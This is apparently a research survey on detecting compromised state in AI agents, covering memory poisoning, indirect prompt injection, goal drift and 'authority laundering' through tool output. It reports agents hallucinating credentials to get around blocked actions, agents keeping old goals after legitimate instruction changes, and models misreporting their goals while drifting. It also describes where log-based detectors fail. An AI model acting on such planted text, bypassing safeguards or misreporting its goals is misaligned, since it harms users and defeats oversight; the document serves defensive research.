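# Detecting Integrity Failures in AI Agent State

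## Agent state, and what it means for it to lose integrity

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads its prompt, chooses an action such as opening a file or sending an email, and receives the result before choosing again. On its own, the model retains nothing from one call to the next. If an agent seems to remember a user's name, other code stored the name and put it back into the prompt. That code, called the harness, assembles the prompts, runs the tools, and reads and writes memory. Agent state is everything that carries over from one step or session to the next and shapes the agent's behaviour, including goals, instructions, memory, history and permissions.

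For a long time state was a minor worry, because most agents took a task, finished it and reset. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out that this kept safety arguments short, since an agent was behaving well if its current prompt was clean and its current tool calls were authorised. This argument does not cover a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks, because its next action may depend on something it stored a month ago. The survey, which covers 435 works, counts more than memories as state, including open commitments, consents, and the conditions under which an agent acts unprompted. An access token that outlives the user's consent, for example, is also state.

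### Where the state sits

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, divide what an agent reads and writes into four stores:

- The working context is the current prompt, with its instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved memories and recent results. It includes the KV cache, the intermediate computations an inference server keeps so that it need not process the same text twice.
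- Session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt.
- Persistent memory holds what outlasts a run: facts, records of past episodes, procedures for doing things.
- The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files and processes for a coding agent or pages and browser sessions for a web agent.

Unlike the other items on this list, the environment is only partly agent state. It can include a notes file that the agent wrote and will read again, which is plainly part of the agent, and a stranger's web page, which hardly is. Both can be stored in the same folder.

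None of the four stores can safely record what the agent is allowed to do. The agent can write to the environment and to memory, and a rollback (restoring an earlier state after something goes wrong) removes turns from the session history. If a user's approval of one payment is recorded only in that history, and a rollback removes the turn where the agent paid, the approval looks unused and the agent can pay again. Shah and Kathrotia therefore put the control state, meaning active approvals and an append-only audit log, in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

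The harness constantly moves content between these stores. It adds observations from the environment to the context, and at the start of a step it also loads rule files and retrieved memories. When the context grows too long, compaction replaces its older parts with a shorter summary. Consolidation merges or rewrites stored memory entries into new ones. These operations can fail by letting in unchecked content, losing information during rewriting, or restoring only part of what a rollback should restore.

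Shah and Kathrotia give a worked example that combines several such failures. An agent opens a web page with an instruction buried in it. The page is large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary leaves out a constraint that the user had set. Some of the page's content is saved to memory. In a later session, the harness retrieves that entry, and the agent takes an action the user had prohibited. The harness then rolls back the files, but the server still holds cached computations from the bad session. The example is constructed, and they note that no single benchmark has yet run such a sequence from end to end, but each step is a routine operation for agents.

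Several of those links cross a trust boundary, a point where content passes between parties or stores with different rights. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, places such boundaries between an agent and the humans, other agents, tools and environment it interacts with. The four-store picture suggests another inside the agent, between working context and persistent memory. Text in working context can influence only the current session, but once it is written to persistent memory, it can influence every later session.

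### How one input reaches a later session

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, write the mechanism down in two lines. At step t the agent has an observation o(t) and a state S(t), and it draws an action from a probability distribution π that depends on both:

a(t) ~ π( · | o(t), S(t) )

The state then changes according to an update rule:

S(t+1) = Φ( S(t), o(t), a(t) )

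Under this rule, the next state depends on the old state, the latest input, and the agent's latest action. Xu and colleagues use S for long-term state only, which in OpenClaw, the personal agent they tested, means a handful of files such as MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md. The rule applies equally well to agent state in the wider sense if Φ stands for everything the harness does between steps, including compaction and consolidation.

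Applying the rule twice gives S(2) = Φ( Φ( S(0), o(0), a(0) ), o(1), a(1) ), with the first observation, o(0), nested one layer down. After a hundred steps, it is ninety-nine layers down. It can still affect the model's choice of action only if every later update kept a trace of it and the harness includes that trace in the model's input.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A web page contains a line telling the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification. The agent reads the page during an unrelated task and saves the line as a user preference. Nothing happens for perhaps twenty sessions, until the user asks for something that involves a login and the agent skips the check. The observation at that step is an ordinary request from the real user, so a filter that inspects only the day's incoming text cannot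 detect the fault, which is in S.

This example combines two attacks. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will fetch, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the model follows them. This can happen because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, with no structural separation between the user's instructions and text from other sources.

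In memory poisoning, an attacker gets malicious content into the agent's persistent memory, and later sessions retrieve it as trusted knowledge. The attack needs only one successful write, whereas an injected instruction must be in the context each time it is to work. Dash and colleagues consider attackers who never access the memory store directly. These attackers leave text where the agent will read it and write it to memory.

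That writing can happen in four ways. The agent may obey an explicit command to remember something, or follow a standing instruction in its system prompt to save whatever seems relevant. Compaction may include the attacker's text in a summary that goes to memory. Or the agent may turn a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure that includes the attacker's step. Only the first requires the attacker's text to look like a command. Another of their examples is a network document which states, like ordinary office documentation, that re-entering one's credentials at a certain helpdesk address is standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi.

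Dash and colleagues measured how often this attack works by running 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, using the same language model for both. After the first session, they checked memory for the planted instruction, then opened a new session with a related question to see whether the agent acted on it. On average, the instruction reached memory in 34% of OpenClaw cases and 67% of Hermes cases. Of the entries that reached memory, 17% affected the later session on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

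Both systems used the same model, so that gap has to come from the rest of the system. Hermes saves to memory more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The figures show that a bad input can carry over from one session to the next. They are weaker evidence for effects "many sessions later", because the test used only one follow-up session, with a question chosen to be close to the planted topic. How long a poisoned entry survives repeated consolidation is a separate question.

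### What integrity means

Baek and colleagues define the integrity of state and knowledge as protection "against unauthorized modification", which is the ordinary meaning of the word in computer security. This definition needs clarification for an agent because the immediate writer is nearly always the harness, which writes to memory at the model's request, regardless of who put the idea into the model's context. In the two-factor example, checking a list of permitted writers would reveal nothing wrong, because the memory tool was authorized to write to memory. However, the tool recorded a user preference based on a web page that had no authority to set one.

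An agent's state has integrity if every change to it was made by a writer that policy permits and was based on a source that policy permits. A state compromise is a change that fails either condition.

Integrity in this sense is separate from truth. Suppose a user misreads his ticket and tells the agent that his flight leaves at ten, when it leaves at nine. The agent's memory is false, but it came from a proper source. If a stranger then emails the correct time and the agent overwrites the entry, although policy lets only the user and the airline change it, the memory becomes true but loses its integrity. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Tracing an action back to a memory therefore explains why the agent acted, but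 doesn't establish whether the memory was correct or whether its source was allowed to write it.

Integrity is also distinct from harmlessness. A web page that plants a preference for metric units in an agent's state does no damage, but it makes a change it was not authorized to make. A user who orders the agent to delete his own photographs may regret it, even though the agent's state remains intact.

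An unauthorized change matters even when it is true and harmless, because a program can test permission at the moment of writing, while truth and harm often become clear only later, after someone has checked the world. The gap that let in the metric units will also let in changes from the next page. Ding and colleagues similarly warn that an illegitimate change of state can produce a correct-looking answer today and irreversible harm later.

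The definition requires a policy, and many agents barely have one. Dash and colleagues found that OpenClaw's system prompt told the agent to save relevant or important information. With a rule that loose, nobody can say that a particular entry should not be there.

Agent state can also lose integrity when a permission lapses. Ding and colleagues argue that a stored record should influence an action only under an authority that is current and unrevoked. Suppose a user withdraws consent and the agent keeps acting on the old entry. The original write was proper and no one has tampered with the entry since. The fault is that a required change never happened, which is easy to miss when checking only for suspicious edits.

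Agent state can lose integrity without an attacker. Xu and colleagues describe agents that turn a passing request into a permanent default, and they measured this drift in ordinary conversations. For example, a user in a hurry says "just send it" about one email, and the agent records that it need not ask before sending. The agent was permitted to write the record and the instruction came from the user, but it covered only that email. Compaction can also drop a constraint that only the user had the right to lift. Both are integrity failures under the definition. An address that was correct when recorded but has since changed is out of date, which is not an integrity failure.

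### The records that settle the question

An agent that skips a security check may be compromised, or its user may have asked it to. The behaviour is the same either way, so telling the two cases apart requires records from outside the model and a rule to check them against. Four terms recur in the research, and the two-factor case illustrates each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input record | A log, outside the agent's reach, of what entered the agent, when and from whom | Session 1, step 3: text of a web page, through the browser tool |
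| Provenance record | Data attached to a piece of state: who wrote it, when, and from which inputs | Written by the memory tool in session 1, from that page |
| State diff | The difference between agent state before and after a step, run or session | One new line in memory: "user prefers skipping 2FA" |
| Policy check | A test, outside the model, of whether a writer or source may make a change or authorise an action | Only the user may set security preferences; the source is a web page; refuse |

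Each of these is weak alone. The state diff shows a new preference, which could be genuine. The provenance record ties the preference to a web page, and the input record confirms that the agent received the page and that the user never stated that preference. Without a policy to check them against, these records show only how the entry got there.

Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. An attacker can also label text in a web page as coming from the user, so the harness has to attach the source label itself when the tool returns its result. Each log entry includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous entry to expose later tampering. The design assumes that the harness is trustworthy and that the operator cannot rewrite the log, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker might still steer the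 agent to an unlogged channel. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the 71 works they reviewed.

### Recall and false positive rate

Researchers who test a detector of compromised state usually report its recall and false positive rate. Recall is the share of real compromises that the detector flags (true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives). Dash and colleagues call recall the true positive rate, its other common name.

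Recall and false positive rate need to be read together, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Even when both are good, they can mislead if compromises are rare. Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks 10,000 memory writes, ten of which are malicious. It catches nine of the ten but also flags about 100 harmless writes, so roughly 11 of every 12 alarms are false. A small harmless sample can also mislead. A detector that raises no false alarms in 100 harmless runs could still have an actual false positive rate of about 3%, which would produce frequent false alarms on a busy agent.

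## Three signs of compromise and the records each must be checked against

A sign is an observable event that may indicate that an agent's state has been compromised. Three such signs are that the agent is pursuing a goal nobody seems to have set, that an unfamiliar component has written to its memory, and that the agent is treating a line in a tool's output as permission. All three also occur in agents that nobody has attacked, so a sign alone is only a reason to check the records.

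### The unattributed goal change

A goal change is unattributed when an agent's plan or behaviour shifts to a new objective and no visible instruction accounts for it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise an email thread. One email contains a false instruction, and the agent also forwards the thread to all the user's contacts. This kind of hijacking is hard to spot because each action can look benign by itself, as forwarding an email does when agents do it so often.

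Agents also add subgoals for good reasons. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooking assistant asked for a healthy dinner recipe and its ingredients. The assistant searches for recipes, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. The user never mentioned the pantry, but checking it serves the request. If the assistant also puts a new skillet in the cart because the recipe recommends a particular pan, Siu and colleagues call that drift, since the user authorised only groceries and no outside source commanded the purchase. The skillet case is less clear than they suggest, because a cookware seller could have put the recommendation on the recipe page to prompt the purchase.

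Drift can also occur when no text tells the agent to change its goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which four models managed a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies held, and each available stock offered either low emissions or high profits. In one setting, the agent received news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured the competing goal but did not instruct it to switch. In another, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size.

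They scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without that pressure. If the baseline agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that fitted its goal and the pressured agent put in 60%, the score was 0.2. A separate score measured drift through inaction, where the agent failed to sell stocks left over from the temporary goal.

All four models drifted to some degree. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore the competing goal, reduced drift significantly. Drift also grew with the time an agent had spent on the temporary goal. Filling the same amount of context with a repeated token mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the system prompt was probably not the main cause. Arike and colleagues suspect the models were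 imitating their own earlier actions, but call part of the evidence for this only suggestive.

Those models date from 2024, and later ones did better on the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that every model they tested except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. However, drift returned when a newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across settings. Each condition had ten runs, and the developers have since released newer models, so the exact pattern may not hold for current agents. In the runs that drifted after a takeover, the session history itself changed the agent's goal, and the log of such a run would contain no instruction to change it.

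Menon and colleagues also tested the opposite case by rewriting the system prompt partway through a run, which is a legitimate way to change a goal. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so a monitor that looked only for changes in behaviour would not have raised an alarm.

The harness has to keep the original goal and every later instruction from someone entitled to amend it, so that an investigator can tell these cases apart. When the plan changes, the investigator searches the input record for such an instruction. If there is one, the policy check is simply whether that person may set that goal. Otherwise, the investigator still has to decide whether the new subgoal serves the old goal, a judgement about meaning that the investigator can't make from a log alone. Siu and colleagues suggest using formal verification or an LLM judge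 for this, but say that doing so accurately remains an open problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a monitor of whole plans needs access to the agent's goal, and lists rules that depend on the goal as unsolved.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) avoids the problem by checking actions rather than goals. A hijacked agent may attempt any action, but the system blocks forbidden ones when the agent tries to execute them. This helps less when the attacker's goal requires only permitted actions, such as forwarding an email.

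Timing is also weak evidence of compromise when an outside text arrives just before an unexplained change. In the stock simulation, emails preceded the drift, but none contained an instruction.

No published study seems to have measured how well a monitor distinguishes goal changes that lack an authorised source from legitimate replanning. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) comes closest, scoring two checks on episodes with an attack. For one model, a check flagged every episode of two attack types even though the attacks had left the plans unchanged, so its high detection rate may come with a high false positive rate. *Get my drift?* (2024) aims to detect when a model has picked up another task by comparing its internal activations before and after it reads outside data. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not show whether the source of the new task had a right to set it.

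### The unexpected memory writer

Suppose a file of user preferences changes at three in the morning, with no session open, and the provenance record lists a writer that has never written to that file before. The change could have come from an intruder, a background summariser that consolidates memory between sessions, a sub-agent saving what it learned on a delegated task, or, where memory is kept in plain files as in OpenClaw, the user editing the file in a text editor.

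Separating these cases requires more than a name in a log. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the record of a memory write also identifies the pieces of text the writer drew on, with their hashes and trust labels. It includes the result of any verification and an authority label for the new entry, which specifies what the entry's source is entitled to decide. The policy check can then test whether this writer may change this part of memory and whether those sources may support this kind of entry.

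A program can check the recorded sources and labels without calling a model. In this design, assigning the authority label requires a model, which is itself open to injection because it reads untrusted text. Shah and Kathrotia leave open whether the entry is true, except where a test can settle it, as it sometimes can for code.

The summariser is a difficult case because it is a permitted writer with many sources. Suppose it condenses forty turns of a session, thirty-nine from the user and one from a web page. A cautious harness gives the summary the lowest trust label among its sources, so the user's genuine preferences fail the check along with the page's contents. Shah and Kathrotia propose summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately, or recording the source of each claim. Both remedies require information about the source, which is often lost in the rewriting.

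A familiar writer is only weak evidence that an entry is sound, since the writer in the two-factor example was the agent's own memory tool. An alarm for unexpected writers can catch someone who edits the store directly, but not an attacker who only leaves text for the agent to read. The alarm is also useless if the harness logs every write under one shared account.

### Authority claimed on the strength of tool output

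Suppose a purchasing agent places an order and cites the head of procurement's approval as its reason. The agent learned of the approval from a tool's output. This may be legitimate, because an approvals system is also a tool. If the agent queries that system and receives the answer "approved", the output accurately reports a decision by someone authorized to make it.

A problem arises when the agent treats other tool output the same way. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this authority laundering: a value that should serve only as evidence gains the power to authorise or steer an action with side effects. Its main example is the log of an automated software build. The agent may use the log to learn which file failed, but not to mark a change as approved or choose an administrator's tool for the next step. A format check won't catch the problem, since "approved"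 is a valid entry for an approval field wherever the word came from.

The system proposed there, CXI, lets an agent quote untrusted text in a comment but not use it to fill a protected field. To fill an approval field from such text, trusted code must extract a narrow value, such as an approval identifier, and validate it against trusted state. A web page can contain a string that looks like an identifier, but the string will fail validation if no such approval exists.

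In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, no unauthorised value, effect or call got through CXI, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 0.75%. The design also depends on the stored approvals being correct and every action going through the gate.

Some claims of authority have no source. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a benchmark study in which agents hallucinated credentials to get around blocked actions. An agent could presumably invent an approval in the same way, and the input record would then contain no approval from anyone.

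To check a claimed approval, an investigator starts with the tool-call log, which lists the tools the agent called with their arguments and results. They use the log to find which tool returned the claim, and the policy to see whether that tool can confirm approvals. They then have to find the approval itself and check that the approver had the right to give it, that it covers this action, and that the agent has not already used it up. Shah and Kathrotia note that retries, restarts and rollbacks can let an agent reuse an approval unless the system that issued it counts its uses.

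Knowing which tool the data came from may not be enough. A ticketing system might return a status field that only managers can set, next to a comments field that anyone can fill. The tool reports both accurately, so the policy has to give authority to particular fields rather than to the whole tool. Even then, checking the records won't catch a bad order that a manager was tricked into approving, because the records will all be correct.

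| Sign | Innocent causes | Record to consult | Policy check | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattributed goal change | Replanning; goal drift | Every instruction received since the user set the original goal | May this source set or amend the goal? | Whether a new subgoal serves the old goal; whether an outside text prompted it |
| Unexpected memory writer | Background summariser; sub-agent; user editing a file | The writer's identity and the inputs it drew on | May this writer make this change on the strength of these sources? | Which claims in a mixed summary came from which source |
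| Authority claimed from tool output | A tool that truthfully reports an approval | The tool call and field that returned the claim, and the approval itself | May this field confirm approvals, and does the approval cover this action? | Whether someone deceived the approver |

### One payment, two histories

An invented example shows why the records are indispensable. A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. During one session, the agent's memory gains the line "Finance approved automatic payment to account X". The line could have got there in two ways:

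- In history A, the agent opened a supplier's web page to look up delivery terms. The page contained that sentence, and the agent saved it.
- In history B, the finance manager, who has the right to approve payments, logged in and told the agent about the approval.

A month later, an employee asks the agent to pay the month's invoices. The agent loads the line from memory and pays account X without asking for confirmation. When the employee asks why, the agent says finance approved automatic payment to that account.

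The payment and the explanation are the same in both histories. The model's choice depends only on the observation o(t), here the same request, and the state S(t), which contains the same line. The model is therefore as likely to make the payment, and to give any particular explanation for it, in one history as in the other.

A detector that reads only the agent's output must flag history A, which is a compromise, exactly as often as history B, which isn't. Its recall on cases like A therefore equals its false positive rate on cases like B. If it catches 90% of the poisoned payments, it also blocks 90% of the legitimate ones. A better model can't help, because nothing in the output distinguishes the two histories.

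Siu and colleagues make the same argument more generally. They define the context of an action as the user's prompt, the steps taken so far in the task, the memory, the state of the environment, the set of authenticated sources, and a graph of which sources may access what. Two runs can produce the same action from identical content, and whether the action is a violation then depends only on this context. In the invoice case, the decisive event happened in an earlier session, so it isn't among the steps of the current task and can be traced only through a record attached to the memory entry.

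The argument assumes that the two memory entries are identical and carry no source label. If the harness stored "from a web page" beside the entry and showed the label to the model, the states would differ, but that label would be a provenance record. The argument also doesn't cover a detector that reads the web page when it arrives, because the inputs differ at that point. Such detectors also have false alarms.

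With the right records, an investigator can separate the two histories in five steps:

1. **Diff.** Comparing memory before and after the earlier session shows one new line, the same in both histories.
2. **Writer.** The provenance record names the agent's memory tool. This is also the same in both, and policy permits the tool to write.
3. **Source.** The provenance record identifies the text that the tool drew on, and the input record shows where the text came from. In history A it was a web page fetched by the browser tool. In history B it was a message from the finance manager's authenticated session.
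4. **Rights of the source.** Policy lets the finance manager approve payments and gives web pages no such right. The entry in history A is a state compromise.
5. **Action.** The record of the payment shows that the entry was in the agent's context at the time. The investigator checks whether anything else authorised the payment, and in history B whether the approval covered this amount.

The action needs a separate check because the verdict on it can differ from the verdict on the memory entry. If the finance manager had explicitly ordered this payment on the day, the payment in history A would be authorised even though the memory entry was still a compromise. The entry should still be removed from memory, but nobody would need to recover the money.

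A monitor can follow the steps in this order as changes happen. After an incident, investigators usually have to work backwards from the payment, which is possible only if each event is linked to the content that led to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that such links are required to trace an injected instruction through several reasoning steps to a harmful tool call.

The records also have to be trustworthy. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades them on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-linked, and digitally signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Hash-linked records might be enough for an internal inquiry into account X. If the company and its supplier disagreed about who had authorised what, signed records would let an outsider verify the log without relying on the company's system.

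### What counts as tracing an action to an instruction

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu et al., 2026) makes this kind of tracing a general requirement. It compares an agent to a compiler, which translates a program into machine operations. A compiler is correct if those operations do what the program prescribes, and an agent should likewise do what its user intended. The paper sets four conditions for this. Instruction integrity requires every action to be causally attributable to an instruction from an authenticated user. The other three restrict where data may flow, protect the agent's judgements from manipulation, and hold tools to their documented behaviour.

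The condition has an exception for delegation. If a user tells the agent to follow a recipe on a website, the recipe's instructions count as authorised within the scope of what the user delegated. Without this exception, agents would be nearly useless, since much of what people want from them is to read a document and act on it. But it is difficult to say where the limit of the exception should be.

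In an example from Siu and colleagues, a cooking assistant is ordering ingredients when it reads a line on the recipe site telling it to use the payment method ending in 9876. The purchase still serves the user's request, but they class it as a violation because only the user may choose the card. Their formal definition, as written, would allow it. The definition requires that the action serve the user's objective, and also that either every source of instructions be authenticated or the action serve the objective. Any action that meets the first requirement automatically meets the second, so the second excludes nothing further. The definition would also allow the payment in history A, as long as paying account X served the request to pay the invoices.

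*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* handles this better by attaching authority to separate fields of an action. A recipe could then fill in the list of ingredients, and a supplier's web page could explain its delivery terms, without either having authority over the card or approvals. Someone still has to specify which source may fill which field, since a general theory of delegation does not supply those rules.

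Causal attribution is also a problem, because the harness can show that a memory entry was in the model's context when the model made the payment, but not that the entry caused it. Siu and colleagues treat identifying the responsible input as an idealised function that real systems can only approximate. CXI cautiously counts anything that could have influenced a protected field as an influence on it, and rejects the action if the influences are unknown. This prevents an attacker from exploiting the uncertainty, but it also blocks some legitimate actions.

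Qu and colleagues compared eleven existing defences with their four conditions and found that none covered all four. They analysed the designs without testing the systems, so their review identifies gaps but doesn't show how often attackers could exploit them.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

Asking the agent why it acted is no substitute for checking the records. In the invoice example, the agent's answer would be accurate in both histories, because its memory does contain a line about approval and that line did lead to the payment. But the agent can't report where the line came from. Its context doesn't include that information, so even if asked to think harder, it could only guess.

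Models can also misdescribe what they are doing, which is one reason Arike and colleagues measured drift through trades rather than self-reports. When asked at the end of each run to state the goal they were following, models that drifted more generally stated a drifted goal more often. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a drifted goal in 240 runs, even though its average score for drift through inaction reached 0.72 in the hardest condition. In that condition, it kept stocks it should have sold while still stating the right goal.

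Menon and colleagues likewise saw agents write messages implying they were following the system goal while their portfolios drifted from it. This need not involve deception. The transcripts suggested that the prompt was ambiguous about whether the agent had to sell its existing holdings, and a more explicit prompt nearly eliminated drift in one model, GPT-5-mini.

An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. If the agent mentions an approval from finance, the investigator knows which memory entry to trace. The investigator then has to rely on the harness's records.

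### Fixing the policy before untrusted text arrives

All of these checks depend on a policy, and an attacker who can influence the policy doesn't need to get around it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent such influence. The system depends on the generated policy reflecting the user's intent, which the paper informally calls the policy integrity invariant.

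Before the agent starts a task, a separate language model reads only the user's prompt and the documentation of the available tools, then writes a policy for that task. A program checks every tool call the agent proposes and denies any that the policy doesn't permit. Tiffany and colleagues keep the policy-writing model away from emails, web pages and other material that could contain a prompt injection, rather than assuming it can resist one.

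Suppose a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent him money last week. The policy can require the agent to list the recent transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender on that list and only for the amount received. The list is outside data, and an attacker might get an entry onto it. But the attacker can't change the test, because it is already fixed and the program uses the list only as input to it.

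The invoice example shows why the order matters. If the harness wrote its policy at the moment of payment, using everything then in the agent's memory, including the line about account X, the policy would probably allow the payment in both histories. The planted line would have no effect on a policy based on the employee's request and a standing rule that approvals must appear in the finance department's own register.

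The policy would also block history B if the finance manager had told only the agent, because her genuine approval would then be in the same memory as the forged one. An approval that must last beyond one task therefore belongs in a protected store, where Shah and Kathrotia put it.

Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and checking whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that completes the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Across four models, task success stayed within a few percentage points of an unconstrained agent's.

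Some of the remaining weakness comes from the user's request. A vague prompt produces a broad policy, and Sapien doesn't check whether the user requested the right thing. Delegating instructions to another document also creates a weakness. If a user says "complete the items on my TODO list", the prompt doesn't contain the items, so Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can then presumably influence that part of the policy.

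Users often add conditions during long sessions, so these sessions need a further precaution. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the harness extract these conditions from the user's messages before untrusted text enters the context, and keep them on a separate list that later text can't alter. Many agents have no such mechanism. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Those rules are only advice to the model, and they appear in the same context as any web page that contradicts them.

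## Experiments on detectors that read a single stream of evidence

Agent frameworks already log tool calls as they run. If a program could detect compromised state from that log alone, operators could skip most of the record-keeping described so far. Researchers have tested detectors that read only this log, and others that read only the agent's output, the text of each step, or the contents of memory.

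### Recall before send

In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) tested whether the tool-call log could reveal one kind of memory poisoning. In this attack, a planted document gets the agent to save a rule about where to send certain emails. In a later session, a routine request leads the agent to look up the rule and email material to an outside address.

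Leong's detector receives only the names, order and times of the tool calls, so it has no access to what the memory tool returned, what the email contained or who received it. It mainly checks whether the agent calls a tool that returns a stored memory and later calls the tool that sends email.

An agent can't send to an address it doesn't have. If the address exists only in memory, and the agent can read memory only through a logged tool, a successful attack must leave a retrieval in the log before the send. Leong draws this as a graph of the routes planted text can take from the memory store to the harmful action. The guarantee holds if and only if every route includes at least one logged retrieval. Leong concedes that this is nearly true by definition and treats the measurements as the contribution.

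As expected, a recall came first in all 289 successful attacks that qualified for the test. These attacks came from eight sets of runs, which covered four models, two ways of looking things up in memory, and two ways of getting material out (email and document sharing).

That is less evidence than it sounds, because many runs repeated the same scenario. The 289 successes came from only 87 distinct scenarios. For zero exceptions in n independent trials, the 95% interval that Leong uses has an upper limit of

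z² / (n + z²), where z² ≈ 3.84

The limit for the largest set was 10.4%, based on its 33 scenarios. Using the 62 successes from those scenarios as n would lower it to 5.8%. None of the eight sets met the 10% target that Leong had registered before collecting the data, and the limit for the sparsest set was 35%.

The structural argument is therefore stronger evidence than the count, but it holds only if the log covers every route to the address. That condition can fail. In a related set of runs, 7 of 40 successful attacks went to an attacker's address other than the one planted in that scenario, which the model had presumably picked up elsewhere or made up.

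### When the framework supplies the memory

Many agents receive their memories without calling a tool, which Leong calls implicit retrieval. Hermes, for example, has memories loaded into its system prompt, so its tool-call log doesn't record their retrieval. In observable retrieval, the agent calls a logged tool, as OpenClaw does. Hermes, whose log would reveal less about retrieval, was also much easier to poison than OpenClaw in tests by Dash and colleagues.

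Leong tested the attack on GPT-4.1 in two set-ups. With a logged memory tool, the attack succeeded in 39 of 60 sessions, and the detector flagged all 39. When a separate retriever fetched the stored text and put it in the prompt, the attack succeeded in 57 of 60 sessions, and the detector flagged none of them. The two set-ups also differed in their tools and orchestration, so the higher success rate may have other causes. The detector couldn't have flagged any attack in the second set-up, because the agent had only email tools and couldn't produce the pattern the detector looks for. The experiment shows that the attack can succeed without that pattern.

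Earlier drafts of Leong's paper explained the missing recalls by saying that the planted rule was already in the agent's context, so the agent saw no need to look it up. A follow-up experiment put the rule in the context every time and varied only whether it was also in memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved the rule from memory in all 108 sessions where it was there and in none of the 108 where it wasn't. GPT-4.1 produced the same counts, although for some of its sessions it is unclear from the log whether the result came back before the agent chose its next action. Leong withdrew the explanation. The prompts told the agents to check their memory, so the result may not hold for more neutral requests.

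Implicit retrieval can still leave traces. In 24 of 28 successful attacks without a prior recall, the agent called the logged save tool before sending. A rule that flags any send preceded by a save would catch those 24, but it also flagged 22 of 33 harmless sends. When the agent neither wrote nor read memory through a logged tool, both rules missed all 53 successful attacks.

Operators can close much of this gap by logging more. Current telemetry standards already support recording retrievals that the framework makes on its own, and Leong's limit applies only to a detector confined to the agent's own tool calls. A fuller log would still not show how events are linked. In 12 of 40 successful attacks with implicit delivery, the agent happened to look something up before sending, almost always an unrelated stored fact. The detector flagged those sessions because of that lookup, even though it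 had nothing to do with the attack.

### The same pattern in ordinary work

Leong's original classifier scored an AUC of 0.99 on 2,520 runs, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen negative case 99% of the time. But the negative cases were 601 poisoned sessions in which the attack had failed, so the test included no sessions from unattacked agents.

The runs were also so alike that the classifier's 19 features took only 22 distinct combinations of values across all 2,520 runs. Nearly every test case therefore had an exact match in the training data, and a lookup table that stored the most common answer for each combination scored 0.99, the same as the classifier.

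Leong then tested the detector on ordinary work, using 13 models and 4,160 sessions. Memory held only harmless facts such as meeting times and deadlines, and the task was to send the team a status email. The detector flagged 24.7% of sessions when checking memory was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. It flagged every session in which a recall preceded a send, and no others. An agent that properly checks a deadline before emailing colleagues about it leaves the same pattern in its log as the attack.

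These rates probably make the detector look better than it is, because a quarter of the sessions started with an empty memory and the detector flagged none of those. Excluding them raises the rates to about 33% and 77%, which are better estimates for an agent that already has stored memories.

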